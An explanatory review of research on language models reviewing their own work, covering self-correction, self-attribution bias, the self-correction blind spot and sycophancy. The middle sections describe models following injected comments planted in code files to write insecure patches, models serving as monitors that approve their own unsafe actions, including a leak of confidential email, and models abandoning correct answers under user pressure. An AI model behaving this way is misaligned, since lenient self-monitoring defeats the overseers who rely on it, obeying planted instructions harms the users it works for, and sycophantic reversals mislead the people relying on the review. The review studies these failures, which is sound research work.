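# How language models review work inside and outside the conversation that produced it

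## What it means for a language model to review work

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such models, and so do coding agents, which let a model read files, run commands and edit code. People use these tools both to produce work and to review it. The work under review, called the *artifact*, may be a code patch, a document, a proof or a plan. Often the model reviewing the artifact has just written it in the same conversation. Song (2026) writes in *Cross-Context Review* that most people read the model's answer and then ask the model to review what it just wrote.

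Asking a language model to review work in the conversation that produced it takes almost no effort and sounds reasonable, since the model already has all the requirements in its context. How well the review works depends a good deal on what else is in that context.

### Context windows, turns and sessions

When a model writes a response, it can draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and on the text in its *context window*. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, defines the window in its documentation page *Context windows* as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude's larger windows hold a million tokens.

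A conversation consists of user turns, which hold what a person or a program acting for them sent, and assistant turns, which hold the model's replies. Markers between the turns show the model which is which. Each new turn joins the earlier ones in the context window. On recent Claude models, the window also keeps the "thinking", the reasoning the model wrote before its earlier answers. On older models, Anthropic's servers remove it. A model that reviews its own code in the same conversation may therefore be reading the reasoning that led to a mistake.

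The model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation with each new message. A new session contains nothing from the old one except what somebody copies into it. Developers can also easily fake the labels that show who wrote each turn. Anthropic's *Messages examples*, an older page, states that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude and that developers can write synthetic ones. An experimenter can therefore show a model the same paragraph as either its own writing or someone else's.

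A new session in a commercial tool may not start empty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each conversation with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and notes that Claude saved during previous sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first. If Claude had saved the note "date functions finished and approved", a reviewer in a new session would see that verdict before seeing any code.

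### Four ways to arrange a review

Suppose a user wants delivery estimates on a web page and asks a model for a Python function that counts business days. The model writes this:

```python
def business_days(start, end):
    """Count the business days from start to end, inclusive."""
    days = 0
    while start <= end:
        if start.weekday() < 6:
            days += 1
        start += timedelta(days=1)
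    return days
```

Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The test `< 6` includes Saturday, so the function returns 6 for a full week when the user needs 5. The *production session* is the conversation in which the model wrote the function, including the instructions, drafts and reasoning.

In a *same-session review*, the user asks for a check in the next message of the conversation. The model's context contains the original request and the code, and may also contain an earlier assistant turn in which the model falsely told the user that the function skips weekends.

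For a *fresh-context review*, the user opens a new session, pastes in the function and asks what is wrong with it. The same model now reads the code without the assurance. It also doesn't know about the delivery page, or that the courier works on Saturdays if the user had mentioned that earlier. In Song's version, the reviewer receives only the artifact and a standard prompt, which asks about factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended environment, possible misreadings and missing content. A variant adds the original request. Song also ran an experiment comparing such reviews directly with same-session ones, and narrowed its conclusions in a second version of the paper.

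In a *cross-model review*, a different model from the one that wrote the function reviews it, in the hope that its different training left it with different gaps. The second model usually also starts in a new session, so a user who sees it catch the Saturday error cannot tell whether the new model or the new session made the difference. A developer can separate the two effects by sending the second model the whole production session, with the first model's replies in the assistant turns.

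Several agents, each a model with its own instructions and context window, can also share the review. Three agents might read the function separately and vote, read one another's reports and argue, or pass their reports to a fourth that decides. The designer chooses what each agent receives. An agent that receives another agent's "looks correct to me" along with the code no longer judges the code independently, even though it is in a new session.

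### Counting what a reviewer finds

Experimenters often compare these arrangements by inserting known mistakes, called *planted errors*, into an artifact and counting how many the reviewer reports. For example, the business-day function might be part of a longer file with 5 planted errors. The reviewer might report 4 findings, 2 of which match planted errors.

- Precision is the share of reported findings that are right: 2 / 4 = 50%.
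- Recall is the share of the errors that the reviewer found: 2 / 5 = 40%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 44%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which makes F1 hard to inflate. A reviewer that flags 40 places and catches all 5 errors has a recall of 100% and a precision of 12.5%. The ordinary average would be 56%, while F1 is 22%. A reviewer that reports only the Saturday error has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 33%. F1 gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight, which may not suit the user. Someone who can dismiss a false alarm in five seconds will care mostly about recall.

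The counts also depend on what the experimenter accepts as a match. Song scores a finding on whether it lies within five lines of the planted error and how many keywords the two descriptions share, with a bonus for naming the right type of error. A vague remark that the weekend logic looks odd might or might not count as a match under such a rule. If the reviewer points out a real flaw that nobody planted, the finding lowers its precision.

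### Finding an error, fixing it, letting it pass

Precision and recall measure detection. Correction is a separate step, and a reviewer can do either without the other. It might report that the function counts Saturdays and then propose `< 4`, which drops Fridays as well. Or, when asked to rewrite the whole function, it might remove the bug without detecting it. Experiments that score only the revised answer combine detection, correction, and the errors that revision introduces into work that was already correct.

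A model can miss an error for two different reasons. It may not know how Python numbers the days, in which case it will miss the error in any session. Or it may be able to flag the error immediately in code that a stranger pasted in, but let it pass in a conversation where it has already delivered the function and the user has said thanks. The second cause is *pressure to ratify*, the pull to approve what someone has already said or decided, whatever its quality.

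The remedy depends on why the model missed the error. A new session removes the earlier approvals but cannot supply missing knowledge. Another model might supply it, as might a test that runs the function on a Saturday. A single missed error is not enough to identify the cause. The experimenter has to keep the error fixed and change the conversation around it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this by putting identical mistakes in the user's turn and in the model's own.

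### The early experiments

Researchers first studied this as self-correction. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, write feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for dialogue responses, based on preference judgements, rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its mathematics score rose from 92.9 to 93.1.

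Madaan and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to the models' difficulty in detecting errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than 5 points, so the models could repair some mistakes that they could not find. The set-up makes the 94% figure only weak evidence of pressure to approve the draft, and an inability to spot the error would explain it at least as well. Song describes Self-Refine as staying within a single session, but in the algorithm Madaan and colleagues give, the feedback prompt contains worked examples, the problem and the draft, with no record of the exchange that produced the draft. That is close to a fresh-context review with the request attached.

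Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged this optimism within the year in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight answers, but accuracy did not rise for any model on any of the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains that others had reported only when they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5 then went from 75.9% to 84.3% on the same word problems. This rule stops a model from changing an answer that is already right, but it can't be used outside an experiment, where the correct answers aren't known in advance.

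Too much approval does not explain these losses, so a same-session reviewer can evidently also err by finding fault. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the word problems, and when it did change one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The prompt may be part of the reason. In an example that Huang and colleagues print, it tells the model to find problems with its previous answer, which implies that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points in the first round when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, and half a point when the prompt asked it to verify the answer. With 200 questions, that is seven answers against one, which is only weak evidence that the wording matters.

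In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the conflicting studies and attributed much of the disagreement to how the studies were set up. Some let the correct answers leak into the process, as described above. Others started from needlessly poor first drafts. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, and only the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts without review and 75.1% after it.

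A review takes extra calls to the model, so a fair comparison gives a simpler method the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a plain majority vote, using nine responses for each. The debate reached 83.0% on the word problems, and the majority vote reached 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no earlier study had shown models correcting themselves from their own prompted feedback in general tasks under fair conditions. They thought the main obstacle was producing reliable feedback, since models revised well enough once they had it. They accepted that self-correction could work in tasks where checking is much easier than doing, such as a list whose items the model can verify one by one, or where reliable outside feedback is available, such as the result of running code. For example, running the business-day function on a single Saturday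 reveals an error, because the function returns 1 instead of 0.

However, Huang and colleagues did not have the same model review the same answers in a new session. Their results therefore show that the models of 2023 were weak at reviewing their own reasoning without help, but not that the shared conversation was the cause.

### What reasoning models changed

Since late 2024 developers have released *reasoning models*, which they train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, often with remarks like "wait, let me check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and treated everything after the model first reached an answer as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. That figure includes right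 answers that the model rightly confirmed, so it is not a rate of missed errors. Usually fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

The improvement seems to have come earlier. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on chains of thought with more reflection, accuracy rose by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through such chains, is consistent with this. Within a model's first solution, 67.1% of the corrections were genuine, but fake corrections and refusals to correct were predominant in later solutions. Both studies look at reflection inside a single chain of thought, which is not quite the same as a review that a user requests afterwards. The eight models Kang and colleagues studied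 are also open ones from 2025, well behind the current frontier.

Models can correct some of the errors that they miss when checking their own work. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, repaired only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five repairs concerned formatting. The study then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or another model, QwQ, had left a wrong answer uncorrected. It cut off the chain of thought just after that answer and prompted the model to ask what had caused the error, what would follow if a step were different, and whether to change its approach. The models then corrected some of the answers.

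## Why a model goes easy on its own earlier output

A language model can rate the same work more favorably when it appears in the model's own turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found this difference in ratings of code patches and of actions that an agent takes on a computer. They call it *self-attribution bias*.

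A monitor is a model that checks whether an agent's work is correct and safe. Developers sometimes use the agent's own model as the monitor and ask it to rate the work in the same conversation. This is easy to build, and it takes little extra computation because the server can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation.

### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a rating:

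- New context: a user's message contains the issue and the patch and asks for a rating. This is a fresh-context review with the original request attached.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it within one response.
- Previous turn: the patch is in an assistant turn, and the user asks for a rating in the next message. This is a same-session review, though a very short one.

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. Its main test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, each with tests that show whether a patch solves it. The issues were chosen from those a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. The models wrote patches and rated how correct they were.

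The study used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that guesses scores 0.5.

AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. The reviewer therefore misordered about 1 pair in 100 when it read the patch in a new context, and 8 to 11 in 100 when the patch appeared as its own. These figures come from a single reviewing model, which the paper's text and a figure caption name differently. A score of 0.99 is also very high for judging code without running it, so the results might differ on harder patches.

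The loss came mainly from the failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of the passing ones. Suppose a reviewer in a new session gives failing patches about 3 out of 10 and passing patches about 8. If the shared conversation added one point to every rating, the developer could raise the pass mark by one point to compensate. But if it raises the failing patches to about 6 and leaves the passing ones at about 8, some failing patches will score higher than some passing ones, and no pass mark will separate the two groups.

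### Approving unsafe work

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether models would approve insecure code. Into the code files they inserted comments that looked like notes from the project's maintainers but were meant to make the model write something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad instruction and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own work. The ratio does not show how often the model approved these patches, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

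In a simulated office, an agent with access to email could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Similar swings in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues treat a model's bias toward its own work as a side effect of having produced it. They think a model that rates its own leak at 0 is probably not covering for itself, because the bias appears across ordinary models that show no sign of scheming. The bias still has the same practical result as collusion between an agent and its monitor.

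### What brings the leniency out

The bias was strongest for on-policy work, meaning work the reviewing model had generated itself. When another model wrote the patches, AUROC in the previous-turn format stayed at 0.99, even though the patch still appeared in the reviewer's own turn. When every reviewer was paired with every writer, the largest shifts generally occurred where the two were the same model. These results also make it unlikely that the follow-up question is simply a more lenient prompt, which would have raised the ratings of other models' patches too. A developer who tests a reviewer only on stored examples from other sources can therefore miss the problem.

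The pattern has exceptions. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 computer-use scenarios, including phishing emails and malware pop-ups, in which the reviewing model had not generated the actions. The ratings still changed when the action appeared as the model's own. Results were mixed for essays that the models had not written. In the paper's ranking, seven of ten models judged these essays more harshly when the conversation presented the essays as theirs, but the main text describes lenient shifts as more common.

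Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues showed models an insecure patch in a new context and told them that they had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings in these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn. Telling a model in a new session that the code came from the same model therefore probably does little to bias the review.

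Khullar and colleagues also varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated the security of code. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest that the rating becomes less strictly on-policy in those cases, because the reasoning that led to the patch is missing from the conversation when the model rates it.

All of this evidence comes from short, simple conversations. Khullar and colleagues did not study sessions with many turns, so their results don't show how large the bias is after an afternoon's work with a coding agent.

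### Identical errors in the user's turn and the model's own

Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings, while Tsui measured whether a model corrects an obvious mistake at all. In one of his examples, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted answer is 3. In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In the internal condition, the model's own turn begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there.

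Tsui calls the gap between the two the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as follows:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn
                  / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)
```

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's turn and 28.4% of those in its own, the blind spot would be 1 − 0.284 / 0.80 = 64.5%. A model that did equally well in both conditions would have a blind spot of 0. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors in the user's turn and 42.7% of those in its own, a blind spot of 57%.

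The average over 14 open models, all run without reasoning, was 64.5%. Tsui used three sets of errors. The first consists of trivial questions like the one above. For the second, he had GPT-4.1 insert a mistake into solutions to grade-school word problems. The third contains harder math problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. The table gives the models' average accuracy, including in a condition where Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

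| Errors | In the user's turn | In the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

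Because the error is identical in both conditions, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. Unlike in a review, however, nobody asks the model to check anything. In the internal condition, the model is continuing a turn that may already look finished, and in the example above it ends the turn, whereas a user's message containing a wrong answer invites a response. Tsui accepts that the text's role and position change together, so he makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

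Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. This is strong evidence that the models could have corrected the errors but did not, and weaker evidence that people should add "Wait" to their reviews. Every item in the test contains an error, so the test does not measure how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. Huang and colleagues had seen this happen when they asked models to find problems in their own answers.

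### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors show whether a model fails to use knowledge it has, but not how often this happens in normal use, because most real errors are not like "1 + 1 = 3". Tsui therefore also took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and showed each mistake to the model that had made it, but in the user's turn.

The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B caught 9.9% of 274 errors in one collection of mathematics problems and 4.3% of 138 in another. When Tsui removed the olympiad-level problems from the first collection, the three models caught between 10.5% and 12.5% of the remaining errors.

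The study's most important qualification is probably that around nine in ten of the models' own errors survived a move to a new session. The blind spot of 64.5% therefore doesn't mean that moving the work will recover most of the errors a model has missed. Many of these errors presumably survived because the model lacked the knowledge to see them, which is also why it made them.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. That seems reasonable, but the test contains only failures, so any second attempt might repair a few by luck. The three models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model may recognise more of its own mistakes.

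The patch ratings suggest that it might, since the model in that experiment separated its own passing and failing patches almost perfectly in a new context. But its task was also easier than the one in Tsui's experiment. A reviewer only has to suspect that something is wrong to give a failing patch a low score, whereas Tsui counted a success only when the model reached the right answer.

### Training on text without corrections

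Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. After a model has learned from a large body of general text, developers train it further on example conversations. The assistant's answers in these conversations are usually polished and correct, so the data contains few examples of an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it. It contains more examples of an assistant correcting somebody else.

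He counted words that typically introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in several training collections. In five collections of ordinary conversations, the median example contained none, and an example at the 95th percentile contained at most two. In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the trivial questions, the share of its own-turn errors that it corrected rose from 13.6% to 61.9%. The share of user-turn errors it corrected fell somewhat, from 79.7% to 67.8%, and this decline accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot. More than 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, so the model seems to have learned to correct itself in general rather than to do better arithmetic.

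This shows that training on corrections can largely remove the blind spot. It does not quite prove that the lack of such training caused it, but other evidence also suggests that it did. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had a small blind spot and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they did slightly better on errors in their own turn. Across the three sets of errors, Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a reasoning mode, recovered from 4.5% of own-turn errors without reasoning, 79.3% without reasoning but with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning.

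Still, reasoning did not remove the bias in the ratings of Khullar and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely corrected their first answers. I think this is largely because of the kind of error involved. A model that has learned to stop and check will catch a planted error that it would never have made, but it has already judged its own mistakes correct once and may well do so again. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, the checking that follows an answer mostly repeats the earlier reasoning.

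Kang and colleagues found that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they most need to check their work. Stopping the reflection once a plausible answer had appeared reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by no more than 2.9%.

### A difference inside the model

Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the models' internal activity. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. He recorded the activation at the last token of an error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's turn, and averaged the difference over many errors. He calls the result the *conversational-role direction*.

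Tsui then subtracted this direction while the model was processing an error in its own turn, which moved the activation towards what it would have been for a user's error. Subtracting it at a moderate strength raised the share of word-problem errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, still well below the 65.2% it corrected when the errors were in the user's turn. A random change of the same size left the rate at 1.9%. A direction calculated from the word problems also worked on the other two sets, except on the trivial questions for one model, which had little blind spot there to remove.

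The experiment is good evidence that the models represent whose turn they are reading, and that this representation affects whether they correct an error. It covers only two small models, and it doesn't explain why adding "Wait" worked better while hardly moving the activation along this direction. There seem to be at least two ways a model can start correcting itself.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They use a matrix for each step to describe how a small change in the model's internal state affects its state at the next step, then multiply the matrices together. The size of the product's largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius and written ρ, determines whether a small error grows or fades when the product is applied repeatedly. They claim that the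 blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then never fades and the model comes to treat it as normal. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its effect on the internal state, measured from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

This proposal has serious problems. The proof of the second claim arrives at the opposite inequality, in which the effect must be smaller than the threshold. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so it isn't useful in the cases that are supposed to have a blind spot. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use a ρ of 0.95, but under their first claim, there is no blind spot to remove at that value.

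Petrova and Vejsiu's reason for treating the user's errors differently is also doubtful. They argue that a user's error enters as fixed text while the model's own error is a disturbance in its internal state, but in Tsui's experiment both errors were fixed text. They report experiments that agree closely with their theory, but the faults in the argument make that agreement hard to interpret. For now the theory is one formal proposal, and I would not base a decision about reviews on it.

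### Recognising its own text

A model may be lenient because it recognises its own writing. Research on this began with *self-preference*, a model's tendency to score its own text above comparable text from others. Khullar and colleagues summarise the main results. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to self-preference.

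Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attributed models' preference for their own output to familiarity. Models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict, and a model's own text usually fits that description. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found in *Play Favorites* that models also favoured the output of related models.

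Some self-preference is also justified, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tasks with checkable answers. They found that self-preference harmed a model's judgement most when the model was wrong.

Self-preference affects how a model chooses between different texts, while self-attribution bias affects how it rates the same text depending on where that text appears in the conversation. A patch is equally familiar to the model in a new session, so familiarity alone cannot explain why the rating changes. Starting a new session removes the cue that the model wrote the patch, but not any preference for familiar text. To remove that as well, the user would probably need a different model.

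Recognition helps explain why the bias was largest when a model rated its own patches. It explains much less of Tsui's results, where the models showed a large blind spot for errors they had not written. The results may differ because only the first experiment asked for a judgement. A model that is continuing its turn may build on the existing text regardless of who wrote it. When a user asks it to rate the text, it has to look at the text again, and recognising the work as its own may then affect its rating. This is a conjecture, since neither experiment varied both who wrote the text and whether the model was asked to judge it.

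### Long conversations

The results above don't depend on the model getting careless in a long conversation, as people who work with coding agents often suspect it does. A model in a long conversation might lose track of an early requirement, or have too much other material in its context to read the code closely. But the trivial questions in Tsui's experiment take up a line or two, and the patches in the previous-turn format came with a single exchange.

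A long session could still make the problem worse, either by burying the requirements in other text or by adding turns in which the model has already defended its work. It could also reduce the problem if the tool shortens the transcript and removes the original wording. Khullar and colleagues say they did not test this kind of shortening. A user who gets a poor review at the end of a long session therefore cannot tell from these experiments how much the length contributed.

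### Sticking to a first answer

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested language models for this bias in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half they replaced that answer with "xx".

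The model's second answer differed from its first 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. Without any advice, the model never changed an answer it could see.

A model that keeps its first answer may be right to do so, so Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with the confidence that the evidence justified. The two matched almost exactly when the answer was hidden and no advice was given. With the answer visible, the model was overconfident by about 21 percentage points, although it had no new information about the city.

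Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer without reading the question again. They gave it a task it could do perfectly, saying which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was evidently still reading the question. This also supports the idea that being asked matters, since a model can often correct an obvious error in its own turn when the user invites it to answer again.

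Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in the conversation than to what they learned in training. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by inventing cities and putting all their latitudes into the prompt, so the model did not need to recall anything from training. The bias remained. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 33.2% of the time when it could not.

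The bias disappeared when the model was told that the first answer had come from a different model. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the model was anchored only to an answer that was its own, or at least one that it had no reason to think was not. Recognition of style cannot have played much part, because the answer was a single letter.

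This need not contradict the finding that stating who wrote a patch hardly changes its rating, because Khullar and colleagues changed the label on a patch that a user had presented in a new context, where there was little bias to remove. Telling a model that somebody else wrote something may be enough to cancel the bias, even if telling it that it wrote something is not enough to create it. The tasks also differ a great deal, since one involves a choice between two numbers and the other a judgement about code. Neither experiment tested whether the sentence "another model wrote this" improves a same-session code review, which would be useful to know.

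Kumaran and colleagues found a similar tendency to stay with a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They also found that the models gave too much weight to disagreement. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified, while its response to supporting advice was close to correct. When Gemma could see the answer, it still overreacted to contrary advice by a factor of 2, once the researchers had adjusted for the boost in confidence from seeing it. A model may therefore keep its answer when nobody objects but abandon it too easily when a user disagrees.

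## How the user's stated view changes a review

Users who ask for a review often reveal their own opinion of the work. A user who pastes in the business-day function and writes "I'm really happy with this, can you check it before I ship it?" has told the model which verdict they want. A user who answers a correct finding with "no, that line is fine" is asking the model to drop it. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model agreeing with or pleasing another party at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy adds to the pressure to approve the work, but it depends on what the user says, regardless of who wrote the work. A new session therefore removes it only if the user also leaves out their opinion.

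### The same objection in two settings

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models accept an objection more readily when it comes from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they picked questions that another model had answered differently and used the other model's reasoning as the objection. The model's first answer was right in about half of these cases, and in the rest the objection argued for the right answer.

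In the follow-up setting, the user raised the objection in their next message. In the side-by-side setting, one message contained the question and both answers, and the model had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model accepted the objection, first across all cases and then only in cases where its own answer was right.

| Model | All cases, follow-up | All cases, side by side | Own answer right, follow-up | Own answer right, side by side |
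|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

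Seven of the eight models accepted more objections in the follow-up setting, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o mini accepted fewer.

On average, the models gave up fewer of their right answers in the side-by-side setting than in the follow-up setting (31% compared with 45%), but they also corrected fewer of their wrong ones (56% compared with 66%). Kim and Khashabi subtract the share of right answers given up from the share of wrong answers corrected and get 24.6 points for side by side and 21.1 for the follow-up. Since about half of the first answers were right, the gain in accuracy is roughly half of each figure, and the advantage of the side-by-side setting is less than 2 points. They recommend that users who want to correct a model frame the question as an evaluation in a new session, which their results support, although the average benefit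 is small.

The two settings differ in who is objecting, but the side-by-side message also takes the model's answer out of the model's own turn, which should make the model less likely to keep it. Most of the models still kept their answers more often in that setting, so the user's influence may be larger than the gap in the table. The wording could also explain part of the gap, because the follow-up message asked the model to assess the objection's reasoning, while the side-by-side message asked it to compare two answers.

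### Reasons and tone

Kim and Khashabi also tested shortened versions of the objection. The models accepted the other answer 24.1% of the time when the follow-up gave only that answer, 43.3% when it included about half of the reasoning, and 56.1% when it included all of it. The rate rose with the amount of reasoning for every model.

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to change its review when a user disagrees, since the user may have a good argument. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements. Successful objections scored slightly higher than the original answers on average, and failed ones scored lower. But reasoning also made wrong objections more persuasive. The models gave up 16.4% of their right answers when they saw only a different answer, and 45.2% when they saw a full argument for it.

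Tone had an even larger effect. The blunt sentence "The answer should be C" contained no more evidence than the formal message, but it succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the formal one. It made the models give up 75.7% of their right answers. DeepSeek V3 accepted the formal message in 8.1% of cases and the blunt one in 83.4%.

A model might take the blunt sentence as an instruction, or as a correction from someone who knows the answer. A user's comments on a review can be ambiguous in the same way. A user who says "Saturdays should count" may be stating a requirement that the reviewer didn't know about, because the courier works on Saturdays. The reviewer should then withdraw its finding, but it has no such reason to do so if the user only says "I'm sure the weekend logic is fine".

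The user may not be able to tell from the reply which of these has happened. Kim and Khashabi report that when the models gave in, they seldom apologised and instead distorted or discarded their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. A reviewer that does this will argue for the user's view as though it had reached that view independently.

### Stating a view before or after the answer

A user can state an opinion with the request or after the reviewer has answered. SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues (2025), compared the two. On mathematics questions, it found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the model's answer and 56.52% when it came after. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) takes this as a sign that models agree more with users who state their beliefs at the start. Both percentages include answers that changed from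 wrong to right, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, so neither measures harmful agreement alone.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in SycEval's comparison. Its weaker objections named a specific answer when they came first, but only told the model it was wrong when they came second. Gupta and colleagues wrote an objection that comes second and also names an answer. Across five tests, naming an answer raised the share of replies matching the user's view by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points.

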